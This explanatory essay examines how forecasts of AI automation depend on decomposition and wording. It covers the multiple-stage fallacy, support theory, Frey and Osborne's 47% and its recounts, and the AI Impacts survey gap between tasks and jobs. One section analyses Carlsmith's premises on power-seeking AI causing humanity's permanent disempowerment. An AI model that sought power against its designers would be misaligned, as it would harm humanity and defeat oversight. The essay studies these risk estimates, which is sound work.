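The AI result is also hard to attribute to decomposition itself. Gemini had more research to read in the version with sub-questions, and some of it was two days newer. No formula combined the sub-forecasts, and Gemini was free to use or ignore them. As with the business students, the improvement came from more sensible levels of confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't worsened from 0.091 to 0.083.

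Someone also has to choose the sub-questions, and AI models seem poor at predicting which ones will matter to their forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the questions on which their forecasts would depend. The researchers then generated many forecasts of the same event and looked for the factual points on which they disagreed. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had randomly shuffled the items between them. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, one model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed on points such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

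A question can be important even if every forecast agrees on it, so a poor match doesn't prove that the sub-questions were bad. Reber and colleagues did not test whether better-chosen questions improve accuracy, but they cite a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which checks whether the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for picking the moment at random. Human experts may choose better, but anyone who writes sub-questions for a panel also has to guess which ones will matter.

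### Long chains push forecasts down

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed Silver's forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written when Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky blames three habits. People multiply probabilities without properly assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other possible routes to the outcome. They also avoid very high probabilities, so listing enough stages can make an event look unlikely.

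The first habit can cause a large error even when each separate probability is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thought Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance of winning each of six stages, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. Before the first stage, he has a 50% chance of winning any given stage, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a candidate who wins the first stage is probably a strong one, so his chance should rise to 68% for the second stage, about 76% for the third, and almost 80% for the last. The correct answer is 13%, eight times higher.

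Yudkowsky thinks people adjust their estimates too little even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. The same problem would affect a panel forecasting AI. If AI can already do nine of the clerk's tasks, including some the panel thought were hard, progress has probably been faster than the panel expected, so the panel should raise its estimate for the tenth task too.

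Reluctance to give high probabilities is a separate problem. If the right probability for each of six stages is 90%, the probability of all six is 53%. A cautious forecaster who says 80% for each stage gets 26%, although no single answer looks unreasonable.

Yudkowsky also attacked an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, and that he left out alternative routes because he thought they were very unlikely. He accepts that it is hard to imagine fully what the success of earlier steps would imply, and that his first attempt had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thinks that going through the steps makes people less likely to overlook obstacles. He says that businesses predict sales much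 better by estimating how many people will complete each step on the way to a purchase, known as a conversion funnel, than by guessing the overall rate.

A funnel is an easy case because businesses usually have records of how many customers drop out at each step, but no such records exist for how often AI gets past the last obstacle to doing a job. Neither man offers a set of scored forecasts, and Trump's victory doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

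A direct forecast isn't a safe standard either, because people often overestimate combinations of events. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that the error occurs in 80% or more of judgements for some events but very rarely for others. If an expert's direct forecast for a job is higher than the product of her answers about its tasks, the product may be too low, the direct forecast too high, or both.

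### Long lists push them up

Listing the different ways in which something could happen tends to have the opposite effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. In their model, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against an alternative *A* is

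*s*(*H*) ÷ [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)]

where *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. If *H* has a support of 4 and *A* has 6, the person says 40%. Splitting *H* into two specific possibilities may remind the person of more evidence, so that each part has a support of 3. The total for *H* is now 6, and the answer rises to 50%, although nothing has changed except the wording.

This problem arises in fault trees, diagrams engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 that car mechanics' judgements of why a car wouldn't start depended on whether the tree listed the components of a part separately. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports that professionals from large international accounting firms judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when the researchers split it into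 four hypotheses that were together equivalent to it.

The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Someone can make almost any outcome look likely by slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to it and then adding them up. In the author's experience, people rarely do the sum. They more often say that there are many ways for something to happen and let the reader assume that the probability is high.

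The higher estimate after splitting may be the better one, because the longer description can remind people of real possibilities they had overlooked. The experiments show that descriptions change judgements, but without a known outcome they can't show which description gave the more accurate estimate. A forecaster can at least check whether the figures are consistent. If the possibilities exclude one another, their probabilities must add up to the probability of the whole, and if they also cover everything that could happen, the sum must be 100%.

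For whole jobs, the two biases can reinforce each other. Listing ten tasks that AI must master lowers the estimated probability of success because the tasks form a long chain, and raises the estimated probability of failure because each task is another way to fail. Both effects move the forecast date for the job later. Listing ways around the tasks, such as replacing the handtruck with a conveyor, would move it earlier. The form of the questionnaire can therefore bias forecasts towards a late or an early date.

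### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain of probabilities about AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and splits the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. His original probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to above 10%.

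Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had 21 superforecasters answer the same questions independently in September 2022. They then discussed the questions, and Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final answers in May 2023, including those of superforecasters who had joined since.

| Premise | Carlsmith's original answer | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced systems that plan and understand strategy becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
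| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.2% |
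| Overall forecast | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median overall forecast is five times the product of their median answers. This gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but a product of medians can differ from the median forecast even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. In September 2022, the median overall forecast was lower than the product of the medians (0.3% versus 0.9%).

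The individual answers from September are a better guide. For 13 of the 21 forecasters, the overall forecast matches the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding. They probably just multiplied, so their overall figures can't serve as independent direct forecasts. A few forecasters departed widely from the product. One forecaster's premises multiply to 0.007%, but the overall answer was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, against an overall answer of 15%. A third's multiply to 16%, against an overall answer of 12%, and a fourth wrote "20% or around 0%". The largest gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but they come from a handful of people, and nobody knows which of their figures is closer to the truth.

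Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) without using the six premises. In May 2023, the median forecasts were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4%, more than twice the 1% for Carlsmith's premises.

This comparison can't show that the chain's estimate was too low, because the two figures are for different events and a forecaster could consistently believe both. The 2.4% allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. It also covers any loss of control that does enough harm, while Carlsmith's estimate counts only catastrophes that meet all six of his premises. The two questions define the AI systems differently too. And the 2.4% is the product of two answers, so it isn't a direct forecast of the catastrophe.

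Separate estimates for each premise show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree, which a single estimate for the whole question would have hidden. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42%, twice his 21%. They were much more optimistic about the last three, giving them a combined probability of 0.5%, one-fiftieth of his 25%.

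The fifth premise shows how hard it is to assume that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith expects serious failures to provoke product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, which is a good reason for a low probability. But a forecaster judging this premise must assume that unsafe systems have gone into use and done enormous damage. In that world, society's precautions have failed more badly than the superforecasters expected, so its response may fail too. We can't tell from the figures how far the superforecasters took that into account when they settled on 5%.

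The sixth premise is largely a question of values. As Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, someone optimistic about the future AI systems would create will see less loss in humans no longer being in charge. No outcome can settle that disagreement, but replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Only the first premise is a capability forecast, and its wording changed the answer more than anything else did. The superforecasters gave 80% to Carlsmith's systems being possible and affordable to build by 2070, but 40% to AGI existing by then. Carlsmith's premise is easier to satisfy because his systems need not outperform humans in every strategically important field, and nobody has to build them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a separate project,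 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave 13% to AGI by 2070. Their definition required cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation. The same superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. If forecasters agree on every later premise, starting from 80% rather than 13% makes the final probability about six times as high.

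## Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent and the task-based recounts

The best-known estimates of how many jobs machines could do also depend on definitions and cut-offs. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2016 a team of labour economists took workers' tasks into account and got 9%. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, cite lower figures like this one as a reason for splitting occupations into tasks.

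The economists who estimated 9 per cent reused Frey and Osborne's scores for whole occupations and didn't ask any experts about tasks. Comparing their figure with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent therefore can't show how experts' answers change when someone breaks the question down.

### From 70 labels to 47%

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne drew on a workshop at Oxford University, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers looked at O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform each occupation's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, and 37 of the 70 got a 1.

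Each label is therefore a direct judgement of a whole job, made with a list of its tasks in view. Osborne and Frey (2018) say in *Automation and the future of work* that the experts assessed each task. But the 2013 paper describes "eyeballing" the tasks and reports one label per occupation, so any combining of task judgements happened in the experts' heads.

To extend the labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET variables. These represent three "engineering bottlenecks", meaning kinds of work that they expected machines to find hard:

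- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to estimate the probability that an occupation would get a 1 from its nine ratings. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings and doesn't assume a linear relationship between ratings and probability.

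To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. The classifier could therefore reproduce the panel's opinions, but this test can't establish whether those opinions were right.

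Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on 702 occupations, which covered 97% of US employment. They called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of workers, those between 30% and 70% employed 19%, and those below 30% employed 33%. The high-risk share depends heavily on the threshold. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculate that it would have been 64% with a threshold of 50%, and 31% with a threshold of 90%.

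Coelli and Borland also doubt the labels. The panel decided that machines could do everything accountants and auditors do, although O*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers and recommending changes to a company's operations. Assuming that data was available also excluded the work of collecting information, which is a large part of many skilled jobs.

The paper doesn't report how far the experts disagreed, but a later survey suggests they may have disagreed a lot. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, asked 35 machine-learning and industry experts about roughly 100 common Austrian occupations. The experts judged whether technology would replace each occupation's typical tasks to a significant degree within ten years. At least three-quarters of them agreed on only 45 occupations. The share who said yes was 83% for stock clerks and 63% for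 accountants.

The experts labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier's result was the opposite. Osborne and Frey say that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the classifier right. But Eatsa showed only that a restaurant can be designed to need no waiters, whereas the standard for labelling a job automatable was that a machine could do every task on its list.

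### How the recounts reached 9% and 14%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do in their jobs, and went through four steps:

1. They matched each US worker in the survey to Frey and Osborne's scores. The survey data grouped occupations broadly, so each worker matched several scores.
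2. They fitted a regression that predicted the score from the worker's tasks and from other characteristics, including education, income and sex.
3. They gave more weight to whichever of a worker's possible scores lay closest to the prediction, and refitted the regression until the weights settled.
4. They gave each worker the predicted score and counted those at 70% or above.

That produced the 9% for the United States. They then applied the same equation to workers in other countries, and the results ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

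Arntz and colleagues attribute the low figure to hard-to-automate tasks within occupations rated as high risk. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 92% for retail salespeople, but only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. These figures show that most of these workers deal with other people, but they do not show that this contact would prevent automation. A bookkeeper, for example, may meet colleagues only to sort out invoices that software would handle without a meeting.

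Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, stayed closer to the original labels. They used Canadian survey data, which Lorenz and colleagues explain had much more detailed occupation codes, to estimate the relationship between the bottleneck tasks workers reported and the risk of automation. They then applied the result to workers in other countries. Their figure was 14% across 32 countries and 10% for the United States.

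All three headline numbers therefore depend on the same 70 labels for their information about what machines can do. The workers' reports only add information about what people do at work.

### What a threshold does to an average

Estimating risk separately for groups within an occupation can change how many workers fall above a high-risk threshold, even when the average risk stays the same. Suppose shipping clerks as an occupation have a 72% risk of automation, so all 100 clerks at a company count as high risk. A survey then finds that 40 of them mostly do paperwork and 60 mostly move goods, and a model gives the first group a 90% risk and the second 60%. The average is still 72%, but only 40 clerks now count as high risk.

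Variation among workers in the same occupation can also move some of them above the high-risk threshold. If an occupation of 100 clerks scores 65%, none of them count as high-risk. If half of them score 80% and the other half 50%, the average is still 65%, but 50 clerks now count as high-risk.

This effect is real but too small to explain a fall from 47% to 9%. In an occupation that averages 95%, at most about one worker in six can score below 70%, because nobody can score above 100% to make up for them. The table applies that limit to Coelli and Borland's figures for the number of US employees in occupations at each level of risk. It uses the lowest score in each band, which makes the limit as loose as possible.

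| Occupation's score | Share of US employees | Smallest fraction that must stay above 70% | Minimum share of US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 16.7% | 5/6 | 13.9% |
| 90–95% | 14.5% | 2/3 | 9.7% |
| 85–90% | 7.9% | 1/2 | 4.0% |
| 80–85% | 3.5% | 1/3 | 1.2% |
| 75–80% | 3.3% | 1/6 | 0.6% |
| 70–75% | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 48.2% | | about 29% |

If every occupation kept its average score, at least 29% of employees would stay at high risk, however much their tasks varied. To reach 9%, the recount must also have lowered the average scores of the riskiest occupations.

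The regression is probably part of the explanation. Workers' tasks predict Frey and Osborne's scores imperfectly, so the predicted scores bunch more closely around the average than the originals, and fewer reach 70% even if the jobs are no safer. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) argue that the variety of tasks within occupations explains a fall from 38% to 9%. Coelli and Borland doubt this. They think the main reason is that the survey data puts workers into 39 broad groups, which hides differences between the occupations within each.

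Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of the statistical model while keeping the experts' opinions the same. They combined their Austrian survey with PIAAC data and fitted two kinds of model. One predicted a yes-or-no label, as Frey and Osborne's did, and the other predicted a score between 0 and 1, as the 2016 recount did. The yes-or-no model put a much higher share of jobs at risk, even when both models accounted for differences in workers' tasks. Looking at individual jobs also lowered the estimates, which partly supports the economists' objection, but the choice of model explains much of the gap.

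Osborne and Frey also object that the regression behind the 9% included education and sex. As a result, a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi gets a lower risk score than a man who has driven one for decades, though a self-driving car would threaten both equally. They also doubt that truck drivers' work varies enough to explain such different results. They defend their own model by noting that it predicts held-out labels well, but this again only measures agreement with the panel.

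The underlying scores may also be more similar than the headline figures suggest. If each score is the chance that machines can do a job, the average score is the expected share of jobs that machines can do. Frey and Osborne's three risk groups imply an average between 39% and 70%. Nedelkoska and Quintini gave another 32% of jobs, beyond the headline 14%, scores between 50% and 70%, and their median job scored 48%, which implies an average between 28% and 62%. These ranges overlap, so the two studies could imply the same expected share of automatable jobs, despite their headline figures of 47% and 14%.

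### A study in which experts did rate tasks

Osborne's later study with Duckworth and Graham (2019) did ask about tasks. According to Epoch AI, 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and intelligent systems rated how automatable individual O*NET tasks were. The researchers grouped tasks into work activities, weighting them by importance, and used 120 O*NET features to extend the ratings to activities the experts hadn't covered. They found few occupations that machines could do entirely.

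This is much closer to decomposition, and the result fits the arithmetic of bottleneck tasks. But it doesn't show that the 2013 panel would have given lower answers if asked about tasks. Different people answered six years later, and they rated what technology could do at that time. Like other exposure scores, their ratings have no dates attached.

### Did the high-risk jobs disappear?

Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could take over the high-risk occupations in "perhaps a decade or two", but also that the number of years was unspecified. In 2018 they said the study "wasn't even a prediction". Researchers checking it have therefore tested a weaker claim, that employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores.

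Coelli and Borland did this for 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when they used the full range of scores: an occupation scored at 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than one scored at 0%.

But most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, the older classification from Autor and colleagues. Employment in routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, against 11 to 12% in other kinds of work. The idea that computers mainly threaten routine work is much older than the 2013 study. Osborne and Frey cite 1960 case studies by the Bureau, in which just over 80% of the employees affected by computers were in routine jobs such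 as filing and record-keeping.

Georgieff and Milanez tested Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk scores on 38 broad occupations in 21 countries. According to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), employment in the riskier half of occupations grew by 6% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in the other half. Countries with more high-risk jobs didn't have slower employment growth overall. Some occupations went against the trend. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, but their numbers grew faster than those of every other group except information technology professionals.

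The second result looks better for the task-based scores, but the two studies don't establish which method was more accurate. They cover different countries, years and groupings of occupations, and only Coelli and Borland checked whether the scores add anything to the older classification. Both studies also test the ranking of occupations, not the size of the headline number. If Frey and Osborne had halved all their scores, their 47% would have fallen to zero without changing the ranking.

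The 9% estimate was closer than 47% to the share of jobs that machines had completely taken over by the end of the 2010s, but only because it was lower. An estimate of 1% would probably have been closer still. The comparison is also weak evidence about capability, because employment can rise in an occupation that machines are taking over and fall in one that they cannot do.

Cash machines are the standard example of why the number of people in a job is a poor measure of what a machine can do. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* quotes the economist James Bessen, who found that the machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch from about 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers in total.

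Other causes can outweigh the effect of technology on employment. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne put at high risk of automation, rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. Employers may also leave a capable machine unused. Even when firms do automate, the change may not appear in counts of jobs by occupation. According to *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020), most of the change in US work between 2005 and 2015 took place within occupations, not through shifts between them.

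More recent employment data has the same weakness. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, but studies in Denmark, where the same AI models were available, found effects smaller than 1%.

### The bottlenecks since 2013

Frey and Osborne's prediction about three bottlenecks is easier to check because they gave it a rough date. They thought machines were unlikely to replace people in jobs involving complex perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence over the next decade or two, meaning until sometime between 2023 and 2033.

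AI can now do much of the creative work that Frey and Osborne considered a bottleneck to automation. They gave mathematicians as an example, quoting O*NET's description of them developing new mathematical principles. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, write fluent prose and compose music. Frey and Osborne did foresee one part of this, writing that software engineers' work might soon become largely computerisable, with algorithms learning to write programs from a human's specification. However, their classifier gave engineering and science occupations a low probability of computerisation because those jobs rate highly on originality.

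The evidence on social intelligence is more mixed. In 2013 chat programs couldn't convince judges that they were human even in a typed conversation, and Frey and Osborne used this to show how far machines had to go. Language models can now hold such conversations convincingly, and can negotiate and persuade in writing. But the bottleneck also includes assisting and caring for others, which often means lifting, washing or feeding someone, and for that a machine needs a capable body as well as social skill.

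The perception and manipulation bottleneck has held up best. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so machines have overcome part of the perception problem, but robots still handle unfamiliar objects in a cluttered home much less reliably than people do. Frey and Osborne expected this difficulty to last, yet the occupations they scored as high-risk had a higher average manual dexterity rating than the low-risk ones, at 36 compared with 22. Coelli and Borland trace the contradiction to the original labels, which showed no clear link between dexterity and being hard to automate. They also found some evidence that physical skill protected jobs. Between 2013 and 2018, employment in the third of jobs that needed the least physical skill grew about 6 percentage points less than in the middle third.

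The 2013 scores were therefore probably too low for much office and creative work and too high for many manual jobs. Frey and Osborne found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer from automation, whereas exposure scores built for language models tend to be higher in better-paid occupations. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so 47% could turn out roughly right even if the list of jobs behind it is wrong.

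The recounts couldn't correct these errors because Arntz and colleagues fitted their regression to Frey and Osborne's scores, and Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same labels and bottlenecks. As in the almanac experiments, adding detail about the parts doesn't remove a mistake that every estimate shares. Workers' reports of how often they negotiate or use their hands can't show that the experts misjudged which of the two a machine would learn first.

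## AI researchers' dates for all tasks and for all jobs

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for dates, which Frey and Osborne's scores lacked, in surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, it randomly chose whether to ask a researcher when machines will be able to do all tasks or when they will be able to do all jobs. If jobs consist of tasks, the date for jobs can't be later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys, the date for jobs was later, by 69 to 104 years.

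### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts invited people to take its surveys if they had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers in 2016, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the two later surveys, which 738 and 2,778 researchers answered. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, even with a $50 reward. Most groups responded at similar rates, but women, highly cited authors and people working in industry were less likely to take part.

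The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), its milestone for all tasks, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its milestone for all jobs, "full automation of labor" (FAOL), is the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". In both versions, the survey tells respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

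Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half gave the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 50 years, the fixed-years framing. (Because of an old typing error, the HLMI version used 40 years instead of 50.)

The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves that start at 0% today and climb towards 100%, with a density *t* years from now proportional to

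*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

They chose *k* and *θ* so that the cumulative curve passed as close as possible to the three points, then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The 50% date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
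| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 figures are based on 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in one place and 2138 in another, probably because the original paper rounded 122 years to 120 in its summary.

### Why jobs should not come after tasks

If a job can be automated only once all its tasks can be, FAOL requires machines that can do every task in every job. HLMI requires all those tasks plus any that belong to no occupation, so it cannot arrive before FAOL. AI Impacts pointed this out after the first survey, in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

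A consistent researcher must also give FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI by any given year. Averaging the curves of many consistent researchers preserves that order, so the averaging can't have created the contradiction. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave contradictory answers. But the groups were random samples of the same population, and many of these researchers would presumably have given inconsistent dates if AI Impacts had asked them for both.

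Under these definitions, a whole job can also hardly be harder than its tasks, because doing a clerk's whole job is itself something a worker does. The FAOL definition even uses "the task" to mean an occupation's work. If anything, FAOL seems slightly easier to reach, since it requires only that machines "could be built", while the HLMI question was about when HLMI would exist.

AI Impacts also published the median answers for 2016 without any curve fitting:

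| Target | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI (all tasks) | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| FAOL (all jobs) | 90 | 0.01% |
| A job the respondent expects to be among the last | 100 | 0% |

The AI researchers therefore expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before they could do the job of an AI researcher. In 2023, the dates for automating the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon were both later than the date for HLMI.

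Curve fitting widens the apparent gap between the dates for all tasks and all jobs from 50 years in the raw medians to 75. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls, which matter most for distant dates. In the half of the 2023 survey that asked about fixed years, nobody gave a probability for any year after 2073, so for those respondents a date such as 2116 comes from the shape of the gamma curve.

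Distant dates are also unstable. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of FAOL rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2037 and 2116. If every respondent's probabilities rose by five points, the 50% date would come roughly ten years earlier, compared with two or three years earlier for HLMI. This may partly explain why the FAOL date became 28 years later in the 2022 survey and then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

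### What could explain the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much. The published answers can rule out some of the plausible explanations as the main cause.

Only the HLMI version told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or an economic collapse to interrupt science should therefore give a later date for FAOL. For this to explain the gap, however, researchers would have to be almost certain of disaster. If the two definitions describe the same event, then

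chance of FAOL ≥ chance of no disruption × chance of HLMI if there is no disruption

Putting in the 2016 medians for the next 20 years gives 0.01% ≥ chance of no disruption × 10%, so the chance of no disruption could be at most 0.1%. Over 40 years, the typical researcher would still have to put the chance of a major disruption at 90% or more. The calculation is rough because the medians come from different people, but no reasonable correction would make the clause explain most of the gap.

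Some people may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the definition speaks of occupations that are "automatable", but the question asks when people expect "full automation of labor", and one version asks how likely it is to "happen". That sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. But the question about the last job asked when it would be "fully automatable" and repeated the reminder about feasibility, and its median was even later, at 100 years. People answered that question before the FAOL question, so misreading the FAOL question can't explain the 100-year median.

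The questions asked before the FAOL question are a more likely explanation for its later dates. People first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then for a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first. The four occupations alone probably didn't make the FAOL answers later, since their dates were all much earlier than FAOL's. But anyone who has just said that the hardest job they can think of will take a hundred years to automate will find it difficult to say that machines will do all jobs in forty.

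Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fit this explanation. Among people in the fixed-probabilities half, the average 50% date, excluding extreme answers, moved earlier by about 38 years for FAOL, 32 for the last job and 22 for AI researchers, but hardly moved for truck drivers. FAOL answers therefore seem to follow the dates for the hardest jobs, as they should if people reason correctly about the last job. So the preparation may have corrected a mistake that the HLMI group made, instead of introducing one.

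It didn't make everyone consistent, though. FAOL can't arrive before a job that is among the last to be automated, yet the median date for FAOL was ten years earlier than the median date for that job. The same people were asked both questions within a few minutes, so unless many of them skipped one, some must have contradicted themselves.

The remaining explanation is that the survey never defines "task", so respondents may picture a piece of work with a clear instruction and a clear end, such as folding a pile of laundry. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, noticing that something has gone wrong and taking responsibility for the result. If "task" has only the narrower meaning, machines could do every task and still be unable to do most jobs.

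In the 2016 questionnaire, the HLMI question came in part one, and the questions about narrow tasks, such as laundry, came in part five of seven. Those examples can't have caused the gap that year by encouraging this reading, though respondents may already have had the narrow meaning in mind.

The 2023 answers partly support the idea that researchers see jobs as more than their visible output. The researchers expected AI to run a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper about it before HLMI, but to do the whole job of an AI researcher only after HLMI. The difference presumably includes choosing which question to study and supervising students. O*NET would list such activities as tasks, but the researchers may not have counted them as tasks.

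If this is what happened, the two dates don't contradict each other, but forecasting a job from its tasks would give too early a date, even with the right formula for combining the task dates. Experts who treat each item on a clerk's task list as a self-contained exercise will give dates that don't account for the work of coordinating the tasks.

The surveys can't show how much the last-job question and the meaning of "task" each contribute, because AI Impacts changed the wording, the preceding questions and the disruption clause together. A crossed design would separate the two effects. Everyone would get the same disruption clause, half would be asked about "tasks" and half about "jobs", and a random half of each group would answer the questions about particular jobs first. Splitting the 774 people in the 2023 FAOL group this way would have made four groups of over 190 each.

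### Asking for a year or for a probability

Wording also affects forecasts when the target stays the same. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities half put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-years half put it 34 years away. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

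The two framings sample different points on what should be one curve, so a researcher with a settled view would answer both consistently. Grace and colleagues found a framing effect in all their prediction questions. They wrote in 2017 that the forecasting literature gives no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they combined the two. The fixed-years framing may produce later dates because people avoid very high probabilities, as Yudkowsky suggests they do in long chains of steps, which would make the curves climb slowly.

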